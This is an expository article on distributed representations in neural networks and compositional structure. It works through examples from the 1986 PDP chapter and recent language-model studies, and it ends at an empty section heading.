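# Distributed representations in neural networks and the question of compositional structure

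## Neural networks, vectors and symbols

A distributed representation encodes each thing as a pattern of activity over many of a neural network's simple computing elements, and each element takes part in the patterns for many things. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out the idea in a 1986 chapter, and today's language models work with patterns of this kind. Logic and ordinary computer programs instead use symbols, which are discrete items that a program can copy, move and join to other symbols in a definite arrangement that affects what the whole means. Since the late 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether patterns of activity can perform the same functions as symbols.

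### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of units joined by one-way connections, each of which has a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the products, and converts the total into a single number, its activation, which it passes on. A positive weight means that one unit excites another, a negative weight means that it inhibits the other, and a weight of zero is equivalent to having no connection. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) present this as the entire mechanism in their two-volume collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing*. No executive supervises the units, and many of them can compute at the same time.

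The simplest rule for converting the total into an activation is a threshold: the unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a fixed value and 0 if it does not. Suppose a unit has three incoming connections, with weights of 2, −3 and 1, and a threshold of 2. If the first and third inputs are on and the second is off, the total is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the unit turns on. If the second input is also on, the total is 0 and the unit turns off. Textbooks usually write the computation as h = f(w · x + b), as do the lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2026). Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, f is the conversion rule, and b is a constant, called the bias, that replaces the threshold (a bias of −2 with a cut-off at zero is the same as a threshold of 2). Many networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of an abrupt threshold.

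Designers commonly arrange units in layers. Input units receive numbers from outside, output units deliver the result, and hidden units sit between them. Hidden units matter because a single threshold unit cannot compute some simple functions. For example, it cannot turn on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold cannot be below zero. It must turn on for either input alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. Two hidden units solve the problem. One turns on if at least one input is on, and the other turns on only if both are. The first excites the output unit and the second inhibits it.

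This example is the smallest case of parity, the problem of determining whether an odd number of inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that perceptrons, networks with only one layer of adjustable weights, could compute parity only with impractically large numbers of fixed feature detectors. They also pointed out that nobody had a good method for training networks with more layers, and many researchers gave up on the approach.

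### The state of a network as a vector

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The activations of a group of units at a given moment, one number per unit, form the group's activation vector. In a tutorial chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's first volume, Michael Jordan starts with an everyday example, representing a man who is 37 years old, 72 inches tall and 175 pounds as the vector (37, 72, 175). A vector with two or three components can also be pictured as a point in space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The arithmetic is the same for a vector with a thousand components, though nobody can picture one.

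To add two vectors, add the components in matching positions:

(3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3)

The order of addition makes no difference. The sum does not determine which vectors were added, since (2, 2) + (2, 1) also gives (4, 3). Multiplying a vector by an ordinary number stretches or shrinks it, as in 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4).

The dot product, or inner product, takes two vectors and yields one number. Multiply the components in matching positions and add the results:

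(3, −1, 2) · (1, 2, 1) = 3 − 2 + 2 = 3

A unit's weighted sum is the dot product of its weights and its inputs. The threshold unit described above computed (2, −3, 1) · (1, 0, 1) = 3. A layer of units computes many dot products in parallel, each with its own weights, and so turns one vector into another.

The dot product also gives a measure of similarity. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. For (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cosine is about 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called orthogonal. Jordan warns against skipping the division, because (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with (1, 1) and 10 with (10, 10), although the angle is the same.

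A network's activation vector is its current representation, and it changes with each new input. The weights persist from one input to the next and store what the network has learned.

### Learning by reducing error

Most of these networks learn by changing their weights. A training procedure gives the network an input and measures how far its output is from the desired one. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

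A unit that multiplies its input by a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. With a weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a desired output of 3, the output is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so the error falls as the weight increases. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from the weight raises it to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and the error down to 1.44. Repeating this step brings the output arbitrarily close to 3.

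Hidden units are harder to train because no one has specified what their outputs should be. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams addressed this in the chapter on learning in Rumelhart and McClelland's first volume. To find a hidden unit's error signal, their method multiplies the error signal of each unit it feeds by the weight of the connection to that unit, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's activation curve. The method is called backpropagation because the calculation starts at the output and runs backwards through the layers. It needs a smooth activation curve, since an abrupt threshold has no useful slope.

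One of their demonstrations bears on the recombination of parts. They assigned a pair of digits to each of five letters: A goes with 12, B with 23, C with 31, D with 21 and E with 13. The network received two letters in sequence and had to produce their digits in the same order, so A followed by B should give 1, 2, 2, 3. They did not give it the rule. The network had five input units, thirty hidden units and three output units, and it trained on 20 of the 25 possible letter pairs. After 260 passes through the training set, it completed four of the five remaining pairs correctly. On the fifth, it gave no clear answer at one position, where the units for 1 and 3 were both at 0.48. A second run from different starting weights got all five right.

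So a small network from 1986 could combine familiar letters in pairs that were absent from its training. The test was fairly easy, though, because every letter had appeared in both positions during training. The three researchers also noted that hidden units could solve the task by simply holding information for a fixed time before releasing it.

### Tokens, hidden states and transformers

Language models use the same components on a much larger scale. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. The network then transforms these vectors layer by layer. The internal vectors it computes, whether for a single token or a whole input, are called hidden states.

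*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and two kinds of layer repeatedly add to it. An attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones using dot products, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds information from the other tokens in those proportions. A feedforward layer, made of ordinary units like those described above, then processes each token's vector separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) picture the running vectors as parallel streams, with attention moving information from one stream into another. The hidden state for "bank" therefore differs depending on whether it follows "river" or "savings". Finally, the network uses the last token's vector to score every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights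 to improve those predictions.

### Symbol structures and the principle of compositionality

A symbol structure is a tree or a formula whose parts keep their identity wherever they occur. Linguists write "John loves Mary" as the tree [John [loves Mary]], where the brackets mark the branches. A logician might write LOVES(John, Mary), where the first argument is the lover and the second is the person loved. In either notation, swapping the two names gives the structure for "Mary loves John" without changing the symbols themselves. The whole tree can also be part of a larger one, such as the tree for "Sue doubts that John loves Mary".

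In their 1986 chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described the essence of symbol processing as the ability to move between a whole structure and its parts. A symbol system can focus on any part and expand it into a whole as rich as the one it came from. It can also pack a whole structure into a reduced form and use that as part of something bigger. Conventional computers do this with pointers, which are memory addresses that let a program refer to an elaborate structure without copying it.

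The principle of compositionality is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine what the expression means. This is the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same three constituents, so only structure can account for their difference in meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege made the idea exact for a formal language by treating a name as standing for an object and a two-place verb as standing for a function from pairs of objects to truth or falsity. "Loves" may then yield truth when applied to John and Mary, in that order, and falsity when applied to Mary and John. People who understand one of these sentences can usually understand the other, a regularity called systematicity.

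Natural languages do not fit the principle of compositionality perfectly. In *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) give the example of "pull strings", an idiom whose meaning does not come from pulling or from strings, though people can still modify part of it, as in "pull legal strings". There is also a formal result that any assignment of meanings to sentences can be put in compositional form if the meanings may be abstract enough, so the principle alone is a weak guide to mechanism.

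Nefdt and Potts draw a more useful distinction for judging a network, between three kinds of compositionality. In process compositionality, a speaker or machine computes the meaning of the whole from the parts. In state compositionality, a theorist can analyse the structure that way, with no claim that anyone does so in real time. Outcome compositionality concerns only the match between inputs and outputs, which memory alone might produce for a stock phrase such as "better late than never". Good answers from a network establish outcome compositionality, but not whether the network computed them compositionally. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models achieve process compositionality in at least some instances.

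### The PDP group and the 1986 chapter

The name parallel distributed processing, or PDP, came from a discussion group at the University of California, San Diego. In December 1981, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton decided to write a book about network models, which they expected to take six months. From January 1982 they met twice a week with colleagues. Hinton soon left for Carnegie Mellon University and became a contributor to the project rather than an organiser. The book was published in two volumes in 1986.

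McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton turned to neural networks for psychological reasons. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, they argued that people are good at satisfying many loose constraints at once. Someone who has never heard of a child's birthday party in a restaurant can still imagine one by letting what they know about parties and about restaurants interact. This was very hard to do with programs built on fixed symbolic scripts.

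The chapter on distributed representations is based on a technical report Hinton published in 1984. It also drew on his 1981 paper on how to build semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled links join concepts, out of parallel hardware. Touretzky and Hinton conceded in *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985) that symbols are harder to manipulate when each is a pattern over many units than when each has its own unit.

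In a tree, the symbol for John occupies one position when he loves someone and another when someone loves him, and a reader can identify it in both. A vector of activations is a list of numbers, and no particular part of it has to represent John. This raises the question of whether networks that work with such vectors can take thoughts apart and recombine the pieces as reliably as a symbol system does, and if so, whether they do it by having something like symbols inside them.

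## What makes a representation distributed

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation. They define a distributed representation as one in which each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

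With three units, a local scheme could assign (1, 0, 0) to cats, (0, 1, 0) to dogs and (0, 0, 1) to trout. A distributed scheme could assign them (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In the distributed scheme, each animal activates two units and each unit responds to two animals, so no single active unit identifies the animal.

Both parts of the definition matter. A network could reserve a hundred units that turn on for cats and stay off for everything else. Many units would then represent cats, and the network would keep working if it lost a few, but this would still be a local scheme with spare copies.

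In the chapter, each unit in a pattern stands for a microfeature, a fine-grained property of the thing represented. A connection between two units works as a weak rule of inference. A positive weight means things with the first microfeature tend to have the second, and a negative weight means they tend to lack it.

"Distributed" is a relative term. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton compares calling a representation distributed to saying that an object is moving, which is true or false only relative to something else. Each unit must represent something, so a unit taken alone is a local representation of that thing. "Distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between two sets, such as concepts and units.

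Treating "distributed" as a relative term helps answer an objection that Roy raised in *A theory of the brain* (2012). McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, a standard example of a local model, has labelled units for letters and for words. Yet the word TAKE activates several letter units, and each of those letters occurs in many other words, so the letter units meet both parts of the 1986 definition of a distributed representation. Roy concluded that the real test is whether a unit means something on its own, and the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had proposed a similar test in 1995. If the term is relative, however, the letter units can be local for letters and distributed for words without contradiction. Roy's test is also stricter than the 1986 definition because it excludes any pattern whose units stand for recognisable microfeatures.

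### Spreading activation and brain regions

Local networks can produce some of the same effects by spreading activation. When the unit for chimpanzees turns on, it partly activates the units for similar animals, so the information stored about those animals also has some influence. Many units are then active, as in a distributed network. Hinton and colleagues admit that the two kinds of network are hard to separate cleanly, and that in some models the distinction almost disappears.

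A memory model that McClelland built in 1981 stores facts about the members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each member has one unit, with links to shared units for properties such as age, education and occupation. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory*, McClelland describes what happens if someone deletes the link between a member called Lance and the occupation "burglar". Activating Lance's name turns on his other properties. These properties partly activate the units for similar members, who are all burglars, so the network fills in "burglar" for Lance too.

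Lance's properties form a pattern over many shared units, as in a distributed scheme. The only difference is that one unit serves as a "handle" for Lance. The handle makes it easy to attach an arbitrary label, such as a name, and easy for the network's builder to know what the network's parts stand for.

McClelland found that local and distributed models could both retrieve memories by content, fill in gaps and generalise, so these abilities do not require distributed representations. The local model needs a unit for every memory. The distributed model avoids that and loses accuracy only gradually as units fail, but its direct connections can hold only a few distinct patterns. McClelland favoured a hybrid that adds units to tie the parts of each memory together, with each added unit serving many memories.

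Distributed representation is also compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs. Hinton and colleagues expected a system to have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, while two different images would be alternative patterns within one module. They described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

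Even within one module, units may differ in how distributed their functions are. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the impairment. A network can therefore learn fairly local representations without being designed to.

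### Superposition and feature lists

The philosopher Tim van Gelder reviewed the competing uses of the term "distributed" in 1991. According to LibreTexts, some writers meant only that a representation extends over many units. Others meant coarse coding, in which units that respond to broad, overlapping ranges of values together specify a precise value. Van Gelder argued that the essential property is superposition, the use of the same resources to represent different items. Different items may be patterns over the same group of units, or one set of weights may hold many associations.

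Van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), uses a stricter definition, in which a single state represents many contents at the same time. A network's weights fit this definition better than its activity does, because the patterns for cats and dogs occur on the same units at different times, while the weights that can produce either pattern are always present.

Mental images are a hard case for the weaker definitions. Some psychologists hold that an image of a scene occupies an area of the cortex, where nearby points represent nearby points in the scene. Such an image extends over many neurons, but they do not regard it as distributed in the connectionist sense. Strict superposition excludes it because each patch of the image depicts only one part of the scene.

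Lists of named features are harder to classify. A semantic network may use the feature "has wings" for every bird, so one resource helps to represent many concepts. LibreTexts counts this as superposition and concludes that superposition does not reliably separate neural networks from symbol systems. That conclusion depends on the looser version of superposition. The semantic network still links each bird to the feature separately, so a programmer can delete one bird's link without affecting the others. In a network with superposed weights, changing what the network stores about one bird also changes the weights it uses for the rest. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark accepted that symbolic systems can also break concepts into microfeatures, but argued that superposition is what makes distributed networks distinctive.

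Van Gelder acknowledged that superposition comes in degrees, since items may share all their resources or only some. The difference between local and distributed representations is therefore also a matter of degree, which suits cases like the Jets and Sharks model.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that one scale is not enough to describe these representations, using Thorpe's example of coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen combinations. One code has a unit for each colour and each shape, so a red circle activates two of eight units. Another gives each combination an arbitrary pattern over four units. Both codes meet the 1986 definition, but Olah calls the first composition and the second superposition (a narrower use of the word than van Gelder's). In the first code, what a network learns about red circles can transfer to red squares through the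 unit for red. The second code needs fewer units, but any transfer depends on accidental overlaps between patterns. Olah notes that people often credit distributed representations with both good generalisation and high capacity, although the two trade off against each other.

### Recall from partial or faulty descriptions

A conventional computer needs an item's address to retrieve it, whereas people can retrieve a memory from a description of its contents. McClelland's example is "He bet on sports. He played baseball", which makes many people think of Pete Rose, although neither clue would be enough alone. Psychologists and computer scientists call this kind of memory content-addressable.

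A program can compute an address from part of an item's content, but only if the descriptions people will use are known in advance and contain no errors. If any clue may be wrong, the program cannot rule out an item for failing to match a single clue. It has to find the item that fits best, which may require a massive search.

In a distributed memory, the clues turn on part of a pattern and the connections fill in the rest. Take four units, with 1 for on and −1 for off, and two patterns to store:

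A = (1, 1, −1, −1)
B = (1, −1, 1, −1)

The weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they match minus the number in which they differ. The first and fourth units differ in both patterns, and so do the second and third, so these two connections have weights of −2. Every other pair matches in one pattern and differs in the other, so its weight is 1 − 1 = 0.

The network can recall A when it starts with only the first half, (1, 1, 0, 0). The third unit receives −2 from the second, and the fourth receives −2 from the first, so both turn off and complete A. Starting with (1, 0, 1, 0) completes B through the same two connections, so each connection helps store both memories.

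Correcting a faulty clue takes more units, so that the correct parts of the description can outweigh the wrong part. Suppose eight units store (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) by the same rule, and the clue is the first pattern with its first number changed to −1. The other units send the first unit a total of 6, which sets it back to 1, and the rest keep their correct values.

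A pattern that is not currently active exists nowhere in such a network. The weights only allow the network to recreate it, so remembering is a kind of reconstruction. In the four-unit network, (−1, −1, 1, 1) is just as stable as A, although nobody stored it. Hinton and colleagues called such a pattern a confabulation. It is stable because of weight changes made to store other patterns, whereas a genuine memory is stable because the weights changed when that pattern itself occurred. They suggested that the person remembering may be unable to tell the two apart. Similarly, McClelland notes that people who hear that someone was shot from 300 yards away are likely to recall later that the weapon was a rifle, though nobody mentioned one.

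The method is not guaranteed to find the best match. A stable pattern violates the network's weak rules of inference less than neighbouring patterns do, but a more distant pattern might fit the clues better. Other chapters of the 1986 volumes address this problem. One uses units that turn on and off at random in a way that makes better matches more likely.

### Generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas

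In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed network makes this generalisation automatically, because learning the fact changes the weights on connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees, and many of those units are also active for gorillas.

Their scheme divides the units into two subgroups. All apes have the same pattern in the first subgroup, which represents the type, and different patterns in the second, which represents what distinguishes each kind of ape. With four units in each subgroup, the patterns might be:

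- chimpanzee: (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1)
- gorilla: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1)
- gibbon: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1)
- orangutan: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1)

Each pattern has a dot product of 8 with itself and 4 with each of the others. The 4 comes entirely from the shared subpattern, because the distinguishing subpatterns are orthogonal.

In this example, one output unit estimates whether an animal likes onions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (In the chapter, onions are also a pattern, in a separate module for the thing liked.) All the weights start at 0, so every estimate is 0. To learn a fact, the network subtracts its estimate from the correct answer, multiplies the animal's pattern by that difference, divides by 8, and adds the result to the weights.

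The difference is 1 for the fact that chimpanzees like onions, so the network adds one eighth of the chimpanzee pattern. Its estimate becomes 8/8 = 1 for chimpanzees and 4/8 = 0.5 for gorillas. It then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions.

| Stage | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Gibbon | Orangutan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees like onions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
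| Gibbons do not | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Orangutans do not | 0.625 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| After rehearsing all three facts | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The corrections lower the estimate for gorillas and also make the network less accurate on the original fact about chimpanzees. If training on the three facts continues until no error remains, the estimate for gorillas settles at 0.25, lower than after the first fact but higher than at the start, as predicted in the chapter.

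After the network learns the first fact, the weights from the ape subpattern and the chimpanzee subpattern each contribute 0.5 to the estimate for chimpanzees. After rehearsal, the ape subpattern contributes 0.25 and the chimpanzee subpattern 0.75. Hinton and colleagues describe the knowledge as becoming restricted to the chimpanzee subpattern, but in this example two exceptions restrict it only partly. With ten exceptions, and twelve units in the second subgroup to keep all the distinguishing subpatterns orthogonal, the ape subpattern would still contribute 1/14. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions instead, the weight changes would have reinforced one another and raised the estimate for gorillas to 0.75.

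The same arrangement can represent a hierarchy of types. The ape pattern can contain a smaller subpattern for mammals, so whatever the network learns about mammals in general also applies to apes. The more general the type, the fewer units it needs. Any set of microfeatures can define a type, so a chimpanzee can be both an ape and a pet. Because the part-whole relation between patterns already represents how instances relate to types, a network needs some other way to represent the parts of an object.

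Generalisation does harm when the items are unrelated, and researchers then call it interference. Orthogonal patterns would prevent interference, but they would also prevent useful generalisation.

### Generalisation in language models

Recent experiments have looked for both effects in language models. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with meaningless names and arranged them in a tree of categories. They mixed sentences about the entities' properties into the training text of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The sentences never stated the categories, but entities in the same narrow category had more properties in common. One entity also had an extra property. The models learned to give that property a higher probability for the entity's closest relative than comparable properties of entities in other categories. When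 the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared.

The hidden states fit the 1986 account. They were more similar for entities from the same narrow category, and a clustering program recovered the whole tree from the hidden states of an OLMo 2 model with a billion weights. But generalisation along the tree was weaker in larger models trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise each fact quickly, which makes shared structure less necessary. How much a distributed network generalises therefore depends on the patterns it has learned, and a network with excess capacity may not learn useful ones.

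A noun can also name a member of a category without being very similar to the category noun, or be similar to it without naming a member. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024), Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra found that the models' judgements about whether a property was inherited varied with the similarity of the two nouns as well as with category membership. Similarity explained many of the models' mistakes. If a model relied only on categories, it would treat every member as equally likely to inherit a property of its category. We would expect similarity to matter under the 1986 scheme, because it represents membership of a type by overlap between patterns.

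In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how newly learned information can spread harmfully into other contexts. They trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning from a fanciful passage that joy is associated with the colour vermilion, a model began to describe polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion. The spread was much weaker for prompts about unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs. It was also predictable, and was greatest for texts whose key word the model had assigned a probability below about one in a thousand before training. The experiment did not isolate overlapping patterns as the cause, but the result resembles the interference that Hinton and colleagues described.

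### New concepts without new units

Learning a new concept in a local network requires determining that the concept needs its own unit, then finding a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected to ten thousand others chosen at random. A given unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being connected to any particular other unit, and a 1 in 10¹² chance of being connected to all six units in a particular set. The chance that any of the million units is connected to all six is only about one in a million. Some researchers proposed indirect pathways through intermediate units, but each pathway would use several units to make one effective connection.

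A distributed network can change many weights slightly so that a new pattern over the existing units becomes stable. One pattern can also gradually split into two variants, as might happen when someone learns to tell two similar birds apart.

Choosing a pattern for a new concept is difficult because the concept affects the rest of the network through the units that are active for it. A random pattern would have many wrong effects, and correcting them would disrupt other knowledge. The ideal pattern is the one that requires the smallest changes to the weights. In 1986, finding such patterns was still a central open problem, and Hinton and colleagues looked to learning procedures such as backpropagation for progress.

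### Implementing semantic networks and rules

Hinton and colleagues thought it more fruitful to see distributed representations as one way of implementing symbolic schemes in parallel networks. Such schemes include semantic networks and production systems, which are collections of if-then rules. Near the start of the chapter, under the heading "Disclaimers", they wrote that it would be wrong to see distributed representations as an alternative to these schemes.

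They added the proviso that distributed representations have powerful and unexpected emergent properties. These include content-addressable memory, automatic generalisation and the selection of the rule that best fits a situation. A theorist working with a more abstract scheme may therefore treat such abilities as basic operations, even though conventional computers cannot easily perform them. Without an account of the underlying network, the theorist would seem to be assuming these operations with no mechanism to explain them.

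The proviso also weakens the disclaimer. Some emergent properties are hard to express in the more abstract schemes. For example, a distributed network can apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. Hinton and colleagues inferred that the abstract schemes may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. An ordinary program, by contrast, exactly describes the steps of the computation that the computer carries out.

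Other researchers disagreed about how much room this leaves for symbols. Two years later, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the word "implementation" in their case against connectionism. Van Gelder, by contrast, argued in his thesis that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic schemes as cognitive scientists usually define them. He later noted in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* that many people simply assumed distribution to be a matter of implementation.

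## How many units a distributed code needs

A local code is wasteful when many things are possible but few are present at once, because most of its units are idle. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues calculated how many units a distributed code can save. They first considered positions in space, which suit a distributed code well, and then word meanings, which seem completely unsuited to it.

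### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into small zones that do not overlap and gives each zone its own unit. With 1,000 units, there are about 32 zones along each side. A dot that moves straight across the square therefore produces about 32 different codes, and Hinton and colleagues use this number as their measure of accuracy. Doubling it takes four times as many units, so accuracy grows only as the square root of the number of units. In a space with k dimensions, it grows as the kth root. (Separate groups of units for the horizontal and vertical coordinates would be much cheaper, but with two dots present they would leave open which coordinates go together, which is the binding problem.)

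Coarse coding represents a dot's position using units that each respond to a large circular zone, called a receptive field, which overlaps many others. A unit turns on when the dot is in its zone. One active unit gives only a rough position, but the dot must lie inside the zones of all the active units and outside all the other zones, and the region that meets both conditions can be tiny.

The accuracy depends on how many times the code changes as the dot moves in a straight line across the space. The code changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the number of codes is about twice the number of zones on the line. The line passes through every zone whose centre is within one radius, r, of it. In a plane, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r. If 1,000 centres are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1, and r is 0.1, the strip contains about 200 of them. The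 dot then produces about 400 codes, compared with 32 in the local scheme.

In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to r^(k−1). With n units, the accuracy a is therefore:

a ∝ n × r^(k−1)

Larger zones make the code more accurate. Hinton and colleagues give the example of specifying a short edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers. Doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32, with no extra units. A local code would need 32⁶, or about a billion, times as many units for the same improvement.

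In a lecture, Hinton uses three grids of large squares to explain why coarse coding needs fewer units. Each square is three times as wide as the cells the code has to distinguish. If the grids are offset from one another, their lines together mark out all the small cells. Each grid needs a ninth as many units as a fine grid would, so the three together need a third as many. In k dimensions, zones r times as wide as the cells reduce the number of units by a factor of r^(k−1). In one dimension this factor is 1, so coarse coding doesn't reduce the number of units.

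A coarse code can use fewer units because each unit is on more often. An on-off unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. In the square example, each local unit is on for one position in 1,000 and conveys about 0.01 bits on average. Each coarse unit is on for about 3% of positions and conveys about 0.2 bits.

Hinton and colleagues thought this might explain why many cells in the visual cortex that detect complex features respond over a large area. The usual interpretation was that large receptive fields help the brain recognise a thing wherever it appears, but they might instead help the brain locate it precisely.

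### The limits of large zones

Coarse coding works only if the things it represents are sparse, with few present at once. If several dots fall within each zone, many different arrangements of dots produce the same pattern. The code gains accuracy in placing one dot but loses resolution, the ability to distinguish dots that are close together. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that zones should be about as wide as the usual distance between things present at the same time. If the units of a local code would already be on about half the time, coarse coding can only do worse than the local code.

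The code must also have the right effects on the rest of the network. Dots that are close together activate almost the same units, so they have similar effects. Coarse coding is therefore useful only when the right response to one position is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. The network could avoid this restriction by first converting the pattern into activity in finely tuned units, but it would then need all the units that the coarse code was meant to eliminate.

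### Arbitrary pairings of spelling and meaning

The spelling of a simple English word gives almost no clue to its meaning. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, but a network that maps spellings to meanings must respond to them in unrelated ways. A network with one unit per word can do this easily, because the letters activate the word's unit and that unit activates the meaning. Hinton and colleagues chose this task because it seemed to favour local representations most.

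Their distributed alternative has three layers. Units in the bottom layer stand for letters in particular positions, and units in the top layer stand for features of meaning. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words, such as all four-letter words that begin with HE. It excites every meaning feature of any word in its set. A feature turns on only if every active middle unit excites it.

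All the correct features of a word turn on, since the word belongs to the set of every active middle unit. The danger is that a wrong feature will turn on too. The probability of this depends on three quantities:

- p is the proportion of words whose meaning includes the feature.
- w is the number of words in each middle unit's set.
- u is the number of middle units that each word activates.

Take a feature that is not part of the word's meaning. An active middle unit excites it if at least one of the other w − 1 words in the set has that feature. The probability that none of them has it is (1 − p)^(w−1), so the probability that the unit excites it is 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). All u active units must do so for the feature to turn on. If the sets are independent, the probability of a false positive is:

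f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With p = 0.2 and both w and u equal to 5, the probability that none of the other four words has the feature is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Each active unit then excites the feature with probability 0.59, and all five do so with probability 0.59⁵, or about 0.07. Rarer features make errors much less likely:

| u | w | p | Middle units per word | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.07 |
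| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000000095 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Each word belongs to u sets and each set contains w words, so the distributed code needs u/w middle units per word. When u and w are equal, it needs as many middle units as a local code. With u = 100 and w = 200, it needs half as many, and the probability of a false positive is only about 5 in 10 million. If there were 1,000 features of meaning, about one word in 2,000 would activate a wrong feature.

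The saving has a sharp limit. Doubling the size of the sets again, to 400 words, raises the probability of a false positive to 16%. The scheme also fails when features are common. With u = 100, w = 200 and p = 0.1, almost every wrong feature turns on. Distributed codes can therefore handle arbitrary pairings efficiently only if each meaning contains a small fraction of the possible features.

The formula assumes that no connections are missing, but it also ignores two things that would reduce errors. Training can adjust the weights to correct frequent mistakes, and connections among the meaning units can suppress features that do not fit a familiar meaning.

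### Damaging a trained network

Hinton and colleagues also reported a simulation with both kinds of correction. The network had 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units, and it learned 20 three-letter words. Each word had a random meaning, in which each feature appeared with probability 0.2. After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time. A local code would also have needed 20 middle units, one per word, so the distributed code saved no units, but the simulation showed how a distributed code behaves when damaged.

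Removing one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words. In 10,000 tests with different units removed, the network made 140 errors. In a local network of the same size, removing one unit would eliminate one word and cause about 500 errors. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. The connections among the meaning units tend to complete familiar patterns, so a slightly wrong input may lead to a similar but incorrect meaning. Hinton and colleagues compared this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which some people with brain damage read PEACH aloud as "apricot".

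Random changes to all the weights of the middle units reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The starting accuracy was lower than before because the network had less time to respond. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had first improved from the same accuracy. The random changes had mostly moved the weights in directions that steeply increase the error, and training quickly reverses such changes. The original learning had been slow because it depended on moving the weights in directions that reduce the error only gradually.

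More surprisingly, the network also got better at words left out of the retraining. When it retrained on 18 of the 20 words, accuracy on the other two rose from 30% to 90%. For another two words, it rose from 17% to 98%. The network improved because every weight helps to store many words, so correcting a weight for some of them tends to correct it for the others. It could not have inferred the missing words from the rest, because the pairings were random. But the effect was fragile. When five words were left out, accuracy on them fell slightly.

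### Storing several symbols at once

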